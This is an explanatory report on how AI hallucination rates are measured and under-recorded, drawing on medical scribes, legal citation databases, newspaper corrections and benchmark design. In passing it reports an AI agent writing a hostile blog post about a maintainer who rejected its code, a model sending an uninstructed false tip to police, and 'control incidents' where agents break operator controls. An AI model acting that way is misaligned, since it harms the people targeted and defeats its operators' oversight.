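Dictation software provides the closest estimate of how often errors get past human review. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites an older study in which 63.6% of notes from speech recognition had a clinically significant error before human review and 7.8% had one afterwards. About one in eight of the faulty notes therefore still had a significant error. The rate could be higher for AI scribes, because an invented examination reads like a real one and is harder to notice than a misheard word, which often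 makes a sentence look odd.

### Complaints and reports to regulators

Hospitals can also count the problems doctors report. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco left in an AI scribe app. The comments covered 467 of 50,123 visits. Among the comments about safety, the largest group (18.5%) described wrong or missing medication details.

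The next largest group (17.2%) was about sleep medicine, but most of it seems to have come from one specialist who commented often. One physician left 151 of the 467 comments, while 415 of the 470 physicians left none. The comments show which problems bothered a few physicians enough to write about them, but are weak evidence of which errors the scribe made most often.

Reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are even less informative about hallucinations. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looked for 903 AI devices in the FDA's adverse event database and in safety notices from 18 European countries. Of these, 826 appeared in neither source. Most of the devices were for radiology, and the study did not separate generative AI from other software. Its problem codes included broad groups such as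 "output" and "computer software" but none for invented text.

No published analysis appears to count adverse events from generative AI separately, and many scribe errors may never enter the FDA's database. Regulators treat scribes mainly as administrative tools, according to *Beyond Time Saved*, which calls for vendors to monitor their products after release and publish the results. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once on the market. For now, a hospital often has to rely on a vendor's own numbers, like those that Texas challenged in the Pieces Technologies case.

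### Errors that automatic checks pass

Since doctors can't review everything, some developers have a second AI model check the first. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, measured how well this works. They had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims, looked up guideline passages and flagged claims that contradicted them. The team used four search setups and repeated the experiment three times, which produced 606 flags.

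A manual audit confirmed 284 of the flags, or 47%, as hallucinations. In 235 cases the claim agreed with the guideline and the checker was wrong. The other 87 claims matched another source or a different edition of the guideline. Because many flags concerned the same statements, the 284 represent 59 distinct false claims, each confirmed by one internist.

| Error in the 59 confirmed claims | Number | Share |
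|---|---|---|
| Wrong numeric threshold, such as a dose or cut-off | 25 | 42.4% |
| Wrong strength or direction of a recommendation | 14 | 23.7% |
| Wrong official grade of recommendation or evidence | 8 | 13.6% |
| Right statement applied to the wrong patients | 6 | 10.2% |
| Guideline section cited for something it doesn't contain | 6 | 10.2% |

The checker also accepted some false claims. The internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found 5 wrong. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%.

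In the study's best result, 1.7% of final answers contained a confirmed error after a model had rewritten the flagged claims, but this counts only errors that the checker was still flagging. Each answer had about seven accepted claims. If 3.2% of those were wrong, as estimated, and the errors were independent, about a fifth of the answers would contain an error that the checker had missed. The plausible range is about 5% to 40%.

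A German team found the same weakness in a chatbot in public use. Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, analyzed all 2,035 conversations from the chatbot's first 129 days. An automated check rated 1,803 of them as good. Experts reviewed 45 of the flagged conversations in detail and confirmed five critical failures. They then read 100 randomly chosen conversations from the "good" group and found four more.

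If 4% of all the "good" conversations had a critical failure, about 72 did, but the team found only five through flags. Because the sample was only 100 conversations, the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 180. Not all of these failures were hallucinations. In one, a user expressed suicidal thoughts and the chatbot did not give its emergency response. This is one of the few measurements from real use with a known denominator, and a hospital that reviewed only flagged conversations would have missed most of the critical failures.

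### The Oxford trial

A model can also answer medical questions well in a test but do little to help the people who use it. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a trial with 1,298 people in Britain, using ten medical scenarios. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

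| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) also notes that people with a model were worse than the control group at identifying relevant conditions. They were no better at choosing the right level of care.

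The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations. About half of the drop from 95% to 34% therefore happened before the model's suggestions reached the participant, partly because people left out symptoms. The other half happened afterwards, when participants failed to pick out the right suggestion or gave a different answer. A benchmark that supplies every symptom in one paragraph doesn't test how people describe their symptoms or how they use the model's suggestions. Bean and colleagues also found that neither scores on medical exam questions nor tests in which another AI model played the patient predicted how well people did with the models.

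The trial measures more than hallucination. If someone doesn't mention a stiff neck, a model can suggest a migraine without stating anything false, and the person may still make a dangerous choice, so eliminating every hallucination would not have closed the gap. The models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better follow-up questions, but only another trial with real people could show how much that helps.

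### Two newspaper corrections

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Ten of the books did not exist, although the list attributed them to real authors such as Isabel Allende. A freelance writer had made the list with AI and had not checked it. King Features, a company that sells articles to newspapers, supplied the supplement, and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* ran it too. Readers noticed the invented titles and posted about them online. The *Sun-Times* removed the supplement from its digital edition, and King Features stopped working with the writer.

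In February 2026 the technology site *Ars Technica* published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular programming library. An AI agent had written a hostile blog post about him after he rejected its code. The article included several quotations from Shambaugh that he never said or wrote. He pointed this out, and the site retracted the whole article. The reporter said he had used AI tools to help extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog and had not checked the results against the original.

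Many people could have caught the error about the books, because anyone could search for them and the supplement ran in two large newspapers. The quotations sounded plausible, and Shambaugh himself was the person most likely to recognize them as false. If the article had attributed them to someone who never read it, they might still be online.

### Whether newsrooms have a denominator

No newsroom appears to have published the share of its AI-assisted articles that contain a hallucination. The BBC and EBU audit gives a failure rate, but for AI assistants' answers to questions about the news, not for articles that journalists published. In 2025, researchers at the University of Maryland ran about 186,000 articles from American newspapers through AI-detection software and estimated that AI had written all or part of about 9%. They did not check whether those articles were accurate.

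A newspaper could produce a field rate by keeping a log of articles that reporters wrote with AI, choosing some at random and checking every quotation, name and number. If only one article in 1,000 contained an invented quotation, the newspaper would have to check about 3,000 articles to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Checking for altered meanings would take longer, because someone would have to compare each article with its sources.

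Existing newspaper corrections mostly concern human errors, which differ somewhat from those of AI models. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* published from 2020 to 2023. In 49 of them, or 21%, the writer had chosen the wrong character for a word's sound, misplaced a digit or used the wrong unit or period. They found only one such error among 620 hallucinated answers from two benchmarks. Wrong names were common in both the corrections and the benchmarks. An editor who has learned to look for human errors may therefore catch a wrong name in an AI draft but not think to check whether a quotation is real.

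### Which errors each source finds

| Source | Most common errors | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiology test | Wrong numbers | Omissions, because the checker examines only what the answer includes |
| Fox and colleagues' note audit | Wrong or added details | Omissions that the AI reviewers considered unimportant |
| Davis physicians' ratings | Omissions | Plausible additions that the physician did not remember to be false |
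| San Francisco physicians' comments | Medication errors | Anything that physicians corrected without comment or never noticed |
| The two newspaper corrections | Invented books and quotations | Small changes to a number or a person's meaning |

Some of these differences come from the tasks. Heart guidelines contain many thresholds, so a model has many chances to get a number wrong, while a reading list contains little except titles and authors. But the way people find errors can also change which kinds are recorded most often. Suppose that 10% of the errors in published articles are fabrications, and that readers catch half of those but only 2% of the others. Of every 1,000 errors, readers would catch 50 fabrications and 18 others, so fabrications would make up almost three-quarters of the corrections. A newspaper that used its corrections to decide what to check would look mainly for fabrications,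 even though they made up only 10% of its errors.

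## What share of failures reaches a public record

Nobody has measured what share of AI failures reaches a public record. Researchers have measured the share for some older kinds of failure, and it is usually small. In one study, newspapers corrected about 2% of the articles that contained factual errors. Doctors and patients typically report about 6% of harmful drug reactions.

Courts may catch a larger share of invented cases than that, because an opponent gains by exposing one. They probably catch a smaller share of real cases that a model has described wrongly.

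### How a failure drops out of the record

A fake citation enters a database such as Charlotin's only if someone notices it and tells the judge, the judge writes about it, a publisher collects the ruling, and someone connects the error with AI.

Misdescribed cases are harder to notice than invented ones. Some errors also help the opposing side, which then has no reason to report them. Hicks cites tests by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up.

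Opponents often find the fake cases, according to Bloomberg Government. In one Texas lawsuit, the only real case in a lawyer's brief was one that the other side had supplied. But a lawsuit may end before anyone checks the citations, for example when a judge dismisses the complaint for another reason. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that federal complaints by people without lawyers contained more citations when they showed strong signs of AI drafting. Courts dismissed 61.1% of these complaints, against 53.6% of the others, and more of them ended at an early stage.

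Software could make misdescribed cases easier to catch. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs, added some false case summaries written by AI, and asked several models to find the errors. Most models with search tools found over 80% of the nonexistent cases. GPT-5 also found 83% of the misdescribed cases, while weaker models found about half. However, only 41% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error. That share would be lower in ordinary filings, because the researchers planted errors in half of the brief excerpts.

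Even when someone notices a fake citation, the matter can end without a ruling. The lawyer in Clio's anecdote warned his opponent privately, and she refiled her brief. The large firm Sullivan & Cromwell wrote to a federal judge to apologize for a filing with invented citations. The *New York Times* reported the letter, according to AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*. A similar letter from a small firm might attract no attention, and if the judge accepted it without issuing a ruling, a database of rulings would not include the case.

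Many rulings also never reach the main legal databases. The law professor Eugene Volokh searched Westlaw for opinions from one 30-day period and found 11 that mentioned probable AI hallucinations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* reports that eight came from federal trial courts, two from state appeals courts and one from a state trial court. Volokh considers the 11 "likely just the tip of the iceberg" because state trial courts hear the overwhelming majority of American cases and their opinions rarely appear on Westlaw.

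*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that state and local courts handle over 90% of civil litigation, but in early June 2026 Charlotin's database listed about 720 federal cases and only 340 state ones. If state courts had nine times as many failures as federal courts, a federal failure would be about 19 times as likely as a state one to enter the database. The real difference is probably smaller, since many state cases are routine debt claims with few legal citations.

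Finally, a judge may find a fake case without learning where it came from. Law360 Canada describes a search of Canadian rulings from January 2024 to March 10, 2026, that found 111 decisions flagging at least 211 nonexistent cases. Courts and tribunals found or presumed that AI was responsible in 82 of these decisions but did not establish the source in the other 29. A database that required a finding of AI use would therefore leave out about a quarter of the decisions.

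Including every faulty citation would risk counting some human mistakes. Liu and colleagues mention a made-up citation in a federal case from 2009, and their software found more than ten human typing errors in citations from briefs filed between 2012 and 2021.

The losses multiply. The table shows an example with invented numbers, except that the 75% is close to the Canadian figure.

| Step | Invented case | Real case described wrongly |
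|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the error | 50% | 10% |
| A judge then writes about it | 50% | 20% |
| The ruling reaches a database | 60% | 60% |
| Someone traces the error to AI | 75% | 25% |
| Share of errors recorded | 11% | 0.3% |

With these numbers, the database would contain as many misdescribed cases as invented ones only if misdescribed cases were almost 40 times as common.

### Estimating the missing rulings from overlapping lists

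The amount of overlap between two lists of the same thing helps estimate how much both have missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They catch and mark some of the fish in a lake, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the lengths of the two lists and *m* the number of entries that appear on both. The estimated total is

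*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*.

Lexis and Westlaw put a warning on rulings that discuss suspected AI hallucinations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives its own June 5 count of these rulings, along with Charlotin's figures for the start of that month.

| List | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |
| Charlotin, US cases | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |

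UNC Law Library does not give the overlap between Lexis and Westlaw. Suppose that 700 rulings have a warning on both. Westlaw would then have marked 700 of the 889 rulings on Lexis, or 79%. If it had also marked 79% of all such rulings, the total would be

889 × 797 ÷ 700 ≈ 1,012.

Together, the two lists would contain 986 different rulings, so only about 26 would be missing from both. With an overlap of 600, the estimated total number of rulings would rise to 1,181.

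The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a ruling more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful here, because both companies collect federal opinions thoroughly and state trial rulings patchily, so they probably miss many of the same rulings. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

For example, suppose there are 2,000 rulings, half of them easy to find and half hard. Each company finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, so each has 900. Their collections have 640 easy rulings and 10 hard ones in common, so the estimate is 900 × 900 ÷ 650, or about 1,246. That is 754 too low, even though neither company did anything wrong.

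Charlotin's count suggests that something like this has happened, or that the real overlap is smaller than 700. Any overlap above about 670 gives an estimate below the 1,058 cases he had already listed. His rules may explain part of the difference, since he includes some rulings in which nobody confirmed that a party had used AI.

Separate estimates for federal and state courts would reduce the bias. Lexis marked 4% more federal rulings than Westlaw but 42% more state ones, so the companies' coverage differs more in state courts. The estimate could instead be too high if each company concentrated on courts that the other neglected, because the overlap would then be too small.

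Even a perfect version of this calculation would count only rulings. A fake citation that no judge wrote about could not appear on either list, so the overlap can't show how many such citations there were, and the figure of 1,012 doesn't measure how many faulty filings passed unnoticed.

### Reporting rates for drug reactions and newspaper errors

Drug regulators have long depended on doctors and patients to report harmful reactions. To find out how many reactions go unreported, researchers monitor a group of patients closely, count their reactions and compare the total with the reports the regulator received. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

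Even in 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median unreported share was 85%. Reporting rates also varied widely between places. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which the national program had received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. At one Australian center, however, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions.

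For newspapers, the best evidence comes from Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon. His team collected 3,600 local stories from ten American newspapers and asked the main source in each to check it for factual errors, according to Slate. About 69% replied, and they found 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers had published corrections for 23 of those stories, or 1.9%.

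Maier assumed that the sources were right, but some may have been wrong. Most of the errors were minor, such as a wrong age or job title, and an editor could reasonably leave some of those uncorrected. Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007) adds that newspapers seemed more likely to correct serious errors and errors in front-page stories, but 23 corrections were too few to establish this.

Most failures never reached a public record because the sources didn't complain. Maier explains in *Let's Talk*, published in Nieman Reports, that only 130 sources told the newspaper about the error. Of those who didn't, some thought the error was too small to matter, some thought a correction would do no good, and some feared reprisals. The 130 complaints led to only four corrections. If the newspapers had corrected all 130 stories, along with the 19 they corrected without a complaint from the source, the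 correction rate would have been about 12%.

Reporting rates can also change quickly. The *New York Times* published about one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004. Slate attributes the increase to the newspaper inviting corrections by email and through a free phone line, not to more careless reporting. When National Public Radio adopted a stricter corrections policy, its corrections page gained nearly as many entries in one month as in the previous two years. A drop in accuracy is very unlikely to explain that roughly 20-fold increase in the monthly rate. A court that starts requiring lawyers to report fake citations could produce a similar jump in recorded AI failures.

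### How far these rates apply to AI

The simplest way to use the older rates is to divide the number of recorded AI failures by them, as the table does for Charlotin's 1,058 American cases.

| Rate taken from | Reporting rate | Failures implied by 1,058 recorded cases |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper stories with errors | 1.9% | about 56,000 |
| One severe skin reaction, Canada | 4% | about 26,000 |
| Drug reactions, median of 37 studies | 6% | about 18,000 |
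| Specific serious drug reactions, median of 19 studies | 15% | about 7,000 |
| Severe skin reactions, one Australian center | 71.6% | about 1,500 |

The highest result is nearly 40 times the lowest, and there is no good reason to choose any one of the rates for courts. An opposing lawyer may win the case by exposing an invented precedent, while a doctor gains little by reporting a drug reaction, so the rate for invented cases should be higher. But the newspaper study counted only errors that the story's source had spotted, and the drug studies counted only reactions that close monitoring had found. Many fake citations may go unnoticed, so the rate for courts could be lower than any in the table.

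The older studies are more useful for checking assumptions. They make it hard to believe that voluntary reporting catches most failures, or even most serious ones. They also show that a rate from one hospital or newspaper may be wrong for another.

Figures from two California hospitals allow a rough estimate for AI scribes. Physicians in San Francisco left comments on 467 of 50,123 visits. If their scribe had hallucinated in 11.5% of drafts, the rate that physicians reported at Davis, about 5,800 drafts would have contained a hallucination. Even if every comment had been about a hallucination, the physicians would have commented on only about 8% of those drafts. The two hospitals may have had different scribes and patients, but the result is close to the typical reporting rate for drug reactions. These comments went to the hospital's own system, so the share that became public was presumably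 much smaller.

### Databases that rely on the press

Two collections cover AI failures of every kind. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, lets anyone submit an incident. Its editors build each entry from published reports, mostly news articles. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software scans news articles from around the world and groups those that describe the same event.

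Both collections therefore depend on what journalists choose to cover. The *Sun-Times* reading list was easy to explain and appeared in a well-known newspaper. A wrong allergy in one patient's record could be far more dangerous, but the hospital has to keep the record confidential, so a reporter would probably never hear of it.

Press coverage can also fade as a failure becomes familiar. *Mata* made news around the world, while few newspapers would now cover a small fine for a fake citation. Suppose that journalists report half of 100 failures in one year and 5% of 1,000 in a later year. A database built on their articles would gain 50 entries each year, although failures had risen tenfold. Such databases are useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody had thought of, but their totals are a poor measure of how often each kind happens.

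Courts could report cases themselves instead of relying on journalists. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026) argues for mandatory reporting of AI-related sanctions. Mandatory reporting would add many unpublished state rulings to the public record, but it would leave out cases that the lawyers settled privately and errors that nobody noticed.

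### What a random audit would measure

Finding the failures that nobody noticed requires checking documents at random. No published study appears to have looked up every citation in a random sample of court filings.

Shah and Levy used such a sample to measure AI use, running an AI detector on 1,600 randomly chosen federal complaints. The detector flagged AI-generated text in 1% of the complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. It wrongly flagged only one in 800 complaints filed before ChatGPT's release.

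KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that a Stanford study of four state courts found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints it examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, excluding debt collection cases. The researchers consider their study the first of its kind in state trial courts.

The Stanford estimate depends heavily on how the researchers set up the detector. With different settings, one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. The researchers calibrated their detectors on filings from Charlotin's database, in which AI use was almost certain. People who cite invented cases may use AI more carelessly than others, so detectors tuned to their filings could miss well-edited AI drafts.

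These studies help with the denominator because they estimate how many complaints people write with AI, but they don't show how many of those complaints contain a fake case. The researchers could check the citations in the complaints they already have, but briefs would be a better choice because they usually cite more cases.

Suppose that federal courts receive 100,000 briefs a year, and an auditor draws 5,000 of them at random, each with ten citations. Software could look up all 50,000 citations in CourtListener, but the database is incomplete, so some real cases would have no match. When Liu and colleagues gave models 132 genuine citations that had no match in CourtListener, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A person would therefore have to check the unmatched citations in Westlaw or Lexis. If a tenth of the citations had no match, the 5,000 searches would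 take one person about ten weeks at five minutes each.

If the auditor found 50 briefs with an invented case, the rate would be 1%, with a plausible range of about 0.7% to 1.3%. The courts would then have received roughly 1,000 such briefs that year. If Charlotin's database contained 30 of them, the reporting rate would be 3%, or about 2% to 4% allowing for chance. Searching the database for the auditor's 50 briefs would give a less reliable estimate, because at a 3% reporting rate it would contain only one or two of them.

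The auditor should also check briefs from before 2022 to learn how often human typing errors produce a citation that matches no case. To measure how often briefs misdescribe real cases, lawyers would have to read a few hundred of those cases and compare them with what the briefs claimed. State courts would be harder to audit because their filings are scattered among many separate systems. Hicks writes that CourtListener will soon add filings from courts in five states, so a state audit could start with those.

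Hospitals could audit signed notes in the same way, and newspapers could audit AI-assisted articles. They could then check how many of the errors anyone had reported or corrected.

The Lancet audit has already done the slowest part of measuring the reporting rate for journals by flagging 2,810 scientific papers with apparently fabricated references. The reporting rate is the share of those papers that carry a correction or retraction notice. Some of the flags were false alarms, so someone would need to confirm that each reference is fabricated before blaming a journal for leaving it in place.

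## Building tests from failures found in use

Recorded failures show developers which errors to test for, but they are a poor guide to how often AI models err. A developer can plant copies of known errors in documents, replay conversations that users flagged as wrong, or have experts grade a random sample of live output. Planted errors and flagged conversations can help compare systems on known problems, but only a random sample gives the failure rate in real use.

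### Planting errors from court filings

LePhantomCite, the Princeton dataset of citation errors, tests systems that check legal documents, not the models that draft them. Liu and colleagues sorted the false citations that courts had discussed into five types. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They also added 300 model-written summaries of what a court had decided, checked each one in Westlaw, and found that only 42 were correct.

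| Type of error | Number in the dataset | How the team produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 158 | Changed the reference to an implausible one |
| Name and reference from different cases | 189 | Swapped in the name or reference of another real case |
| Wrong page | 177 | Changed the page number |
| Misquotation | 167 | Replaced one or two words with near-synonyms |
| Misdescribed ruling | 416 | Altered the description of the ruling, or used a model's own false summary |

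The planted errors can be easier or harder to catch than the originals. In a Nevada case, a plaintiff cited *Graham v. Nyquist*, a nonexistent case with a plausible name. The team's invented cases have implausible volume or page numbers, which a checker might notice without searching for the case. The planted misquotations keep the meaning and change only a word or two, so they are subtler than the real example, in which a plaintiff attributed to the Supreme Court a quotation that does not appear in its decision.

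With search tools, GPT-5 found just 18.2% of the wrong page numbers. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a checklist for benchmark designers, advises them to check whether failures reflect something other than the skill they want to test. Free legal databases often lack the official page numbers, so the 18.2% seems to reflect GPT-5's access to data more than its ability to read a ruling.

The dataset also inherits the reporting bias of court records, so it is unlikely to include kinds of errors that judges rarely notice. The mix of error types also differs from that in real filings, because the team planted similar numbers of most types to test checkers on all of them. Liu and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to real filings and ask other researchers to add naturally occurring errors.

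### How precision falls when errors are rare

Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5 found 82.8% of the planted errors and had an F1 score of 60.5%. F1 combines recall (*r*), the share of errors that a system finds, with precision (*p*), the share of its flags that are correct:

F1 = 2*pr* ÷ (*p* + *r*).

Solving for precision gives

*p* = F1 × *r* ÷ (2*r* − F1) = 0.605 × 0.828 ÷ (1.656 − 0.605) ≈ 0.477.

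More than half of GPT-5's flags were therefore false alarms. The paper dated May 4, 2026 lists precision as 47.6%, which matches apart from rounding. The 41% given earlier seems to come from another version of the results.

These scores count passages of text, not citations or whole briefs. A flag is correct if it contains the planted passage or forms part of it, so two flags on the same error can both count as correct, which can inflate recall. This may help explain why GPT-5's overall recall is higher than its results by error type imply. It found 82.6% of misquotations and 84.0% of misdescribed rulings, but only 18.2% of wrong page numbers. Even if it had found every nonexistent or misnamed case, its recall on the dataset's mix of errors would be only about 78%. Another possible explanation is that the test portion contained fewer wrong page numbers than the full dataset.

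The full dataset has errors in 1,107 of its 4,499 citations (24.6%). The team tested GPT-5 on 390 of the 1,300 excerpts. If those excerpts were typical of the full dataset, they contained about 332 errors and 1,018 correct citations. GPT-5's scores would then imply that it caught about 275 of the errors and wrongly flagged about 303 correct citations, or about 30 of every 100.

The table applies the same recall and false alarm rate to 10,000 citations.

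| Share of citations with an error | Errors | Errors found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6% | 2,460 | 2,037 | 2,243 | 48% |
| 5% | 500 | 414 | 2,826 | 13% |
| 1% | 100 | 83 | 2,945 | 2.7% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 2,972 | 0.3% |

When 1% of citations contain an error, only about one flag in 37 is correct. The system is as good at finding errors as it was in the test, but it now has far more correct citations to flag by mistake. A court clerk would still save some work by checking about 3,000 flags instead of 10,000 citations, but would miss 17 of the 100 errors. A judge who treated each flag as evidence of misconduct would usually be wrong. For half of the flags to be correct, false alarms would have to fall from 30 to less than 1 per 100 correct citations.

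Better access to case law would prevent only a small share of the false alarms, since about 30 of the roughly 303 involved genuine citations missing from CourtListener.

The false alarm rate and recall could also change in real briefs. The excerpts contained a median of two citations, and GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit on 36.7% of the excerpts. The longest brief the team collected had more than 1,000 citations. A system that runs out of steps on a paragraph would probably miss many errors in a document that long unless it had a much higher step limit.

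### Replaying conversations that users flagged

OpenAI tests new models on real conversations in which users flagged an error, so nobody has to invent one. It gives each conversation to the new model and scores the reply on whether it contains any factual error and whether it repeats the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol improved slightly over GPT-5.5 on the first score but significantly on the second. Both scores are necessary because a model can correct the birthday that a user complained about but get the person's university wrong.

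GPT-6 Astra improved on both scores. According to OpenAI, its advantage over Sol was greatest at settings that allow little time for reasoning.

The main weakness is that users flag only errors they notice. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar drug may accept a wrong dose that an expert would report. A test built from their reports could therefore contain many errors that are easy to recognize and few of those most likely to mislead people.

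A test built from flagged conversations can also favor a new model over the older ones that made the errors. Suppose an old model and a new model each answer the same 1,000 requests and get 50 wrong, with only 5 of those 50 in common. If users flag all 50 of the old model's errors, and the old model repeats them in the test, it fails on 50 conversations and the new model fails on 5. The new model looks ten times as reliable, although both got 5% of the original requests wrong.

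OpenAI says the conversations came from users of its earlier models but doesn't say how many came from each, so readers can't tell how much this effect helped Sol or Astra. OpenAI could reduce the effect by waiting until users had flagged the new model's errors too, then testing both models on equal numbers of conversations from each. It does warn that the conversations are not representative.

### Grading a random sample of live output

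Random sampling includes errors that users never noticed. Experts who read a random sample of the Parkinson's chatbot's output found critical failures that an automatic check had missed. Human assessors also graded live answers in the Korean finance field test.

OpenAI samples uniformly from the ChatGPT conversations it can use, but a model grades the sampled conversations. OpenAI warns that these grades may be imprecise for rare behaviors, for the same reason that precision falls in the citation test.

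Expert grading takes much longer. If 1% of answers contain a serious error, experts would have to read about 10,000 answers to find 100 that do. At ten minutes per answer, that would take one person working full time most of a year.

A random sample can also miss rare kinds of failure. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If experts read 2,000 conversations and 8 kinds of failure appear exactly once, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind is about 8 ÷ 2,000, or 0.4%.

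A developer who recalculates this figure every day and releases the model as soon as it looks low enough may be misled by a lucky result and stop testing too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real coding sessions, this limit was tighter than one from the older method. The paper also extends the method to tests whose tasks differ from those in real use and to imperfect automatic graders.

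The result depends on what the developer counts as a new kind of failure. If all invented citations are one kind, then once a model has cited an invented court case, an invented citation in a medical report doesn't count as new. The limit also doesn't measure how often known failures will recur, so a model could have almost no undiscovered kinds of failure and still hallucinate often.

### Known failures and private logs

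Once developers know which failures a test contains, they can train models to avoid those examples without making the models more reliable in general. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) describes a research team that in 2015 claimed a 10.2% relative improvement over the best previous result. The team had submitted 200 models for scoring on the dataset, more than all other entrants combined.

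Norman and colleagues want developers to have repeatable internal tests, so that they don't practice on the public ones. They also want testers to publish their questions, code and scores. But developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which is one reason firms such as Artificial Analysis keep theirs private.

OpenAI has good reason not to publish its users' conversations, but without them outsiders can't check whether a user's complaint was right or whether the grader treated each model fairly. The GPT-6 Astra card notes that OpenAI built several of its alignment tests after the model had finished training, but it does not say this about the flagged conversations in its hallucination section.

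OpenAI could divide the flagged examples by date, train on the older ones and test only on those flagged afterward. It could also let outside graders see a random sample, with personal details removed. Together, these steps would make an improvement in the score easier to trust, though neither would reveal errors that users missed.

### Whether incident-reporting rules cover fabrication

Outside testers could build better tests if companies had to report failures. But most recent rules and proposals concern rare disasters or AI systems that escape their operators' control.

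The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the European Union to report serious incidents, meaning malfunctions and other events that directly or indirectly lead to outcomes such as death or serious harm to health. An invented drug allergy that contributed to a patient's death could qualify if the law classed the scribe as high-risk, but an invented precedent that only wasted a judge's time presumably would not. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The draft guidance does not address the Act's separate duty for the most powerful general-purpose models.

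*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that the United States has no general requirement for companies to disclose dangerous AI behavior that has not caused concrete harm. Existing laws cover consequences such as data breaches and losses that matter to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product's safety, much as Texas did against Pieces Technologies, but such action doesn't create a record of individual errors.

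New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will give developers of the most powerful models 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Ordinary fabrications fall well below that threshold. The reports will be exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), so outside testers could not request them under that law.

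In October 2026 three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents". Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that these occur when an AI agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and breaks its operator's controls. A false statement alone would not count. During testing, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. That might qualify because the model acted without instructions, but not because the tip was false.

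Some proposals are broader. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. A fake precedent that an opponent caught before the judge relied on it would arguably qualify. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, argues that voluntary reporting channels are generally better for less severe events. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would make reporting mandatory but focuses on national security.

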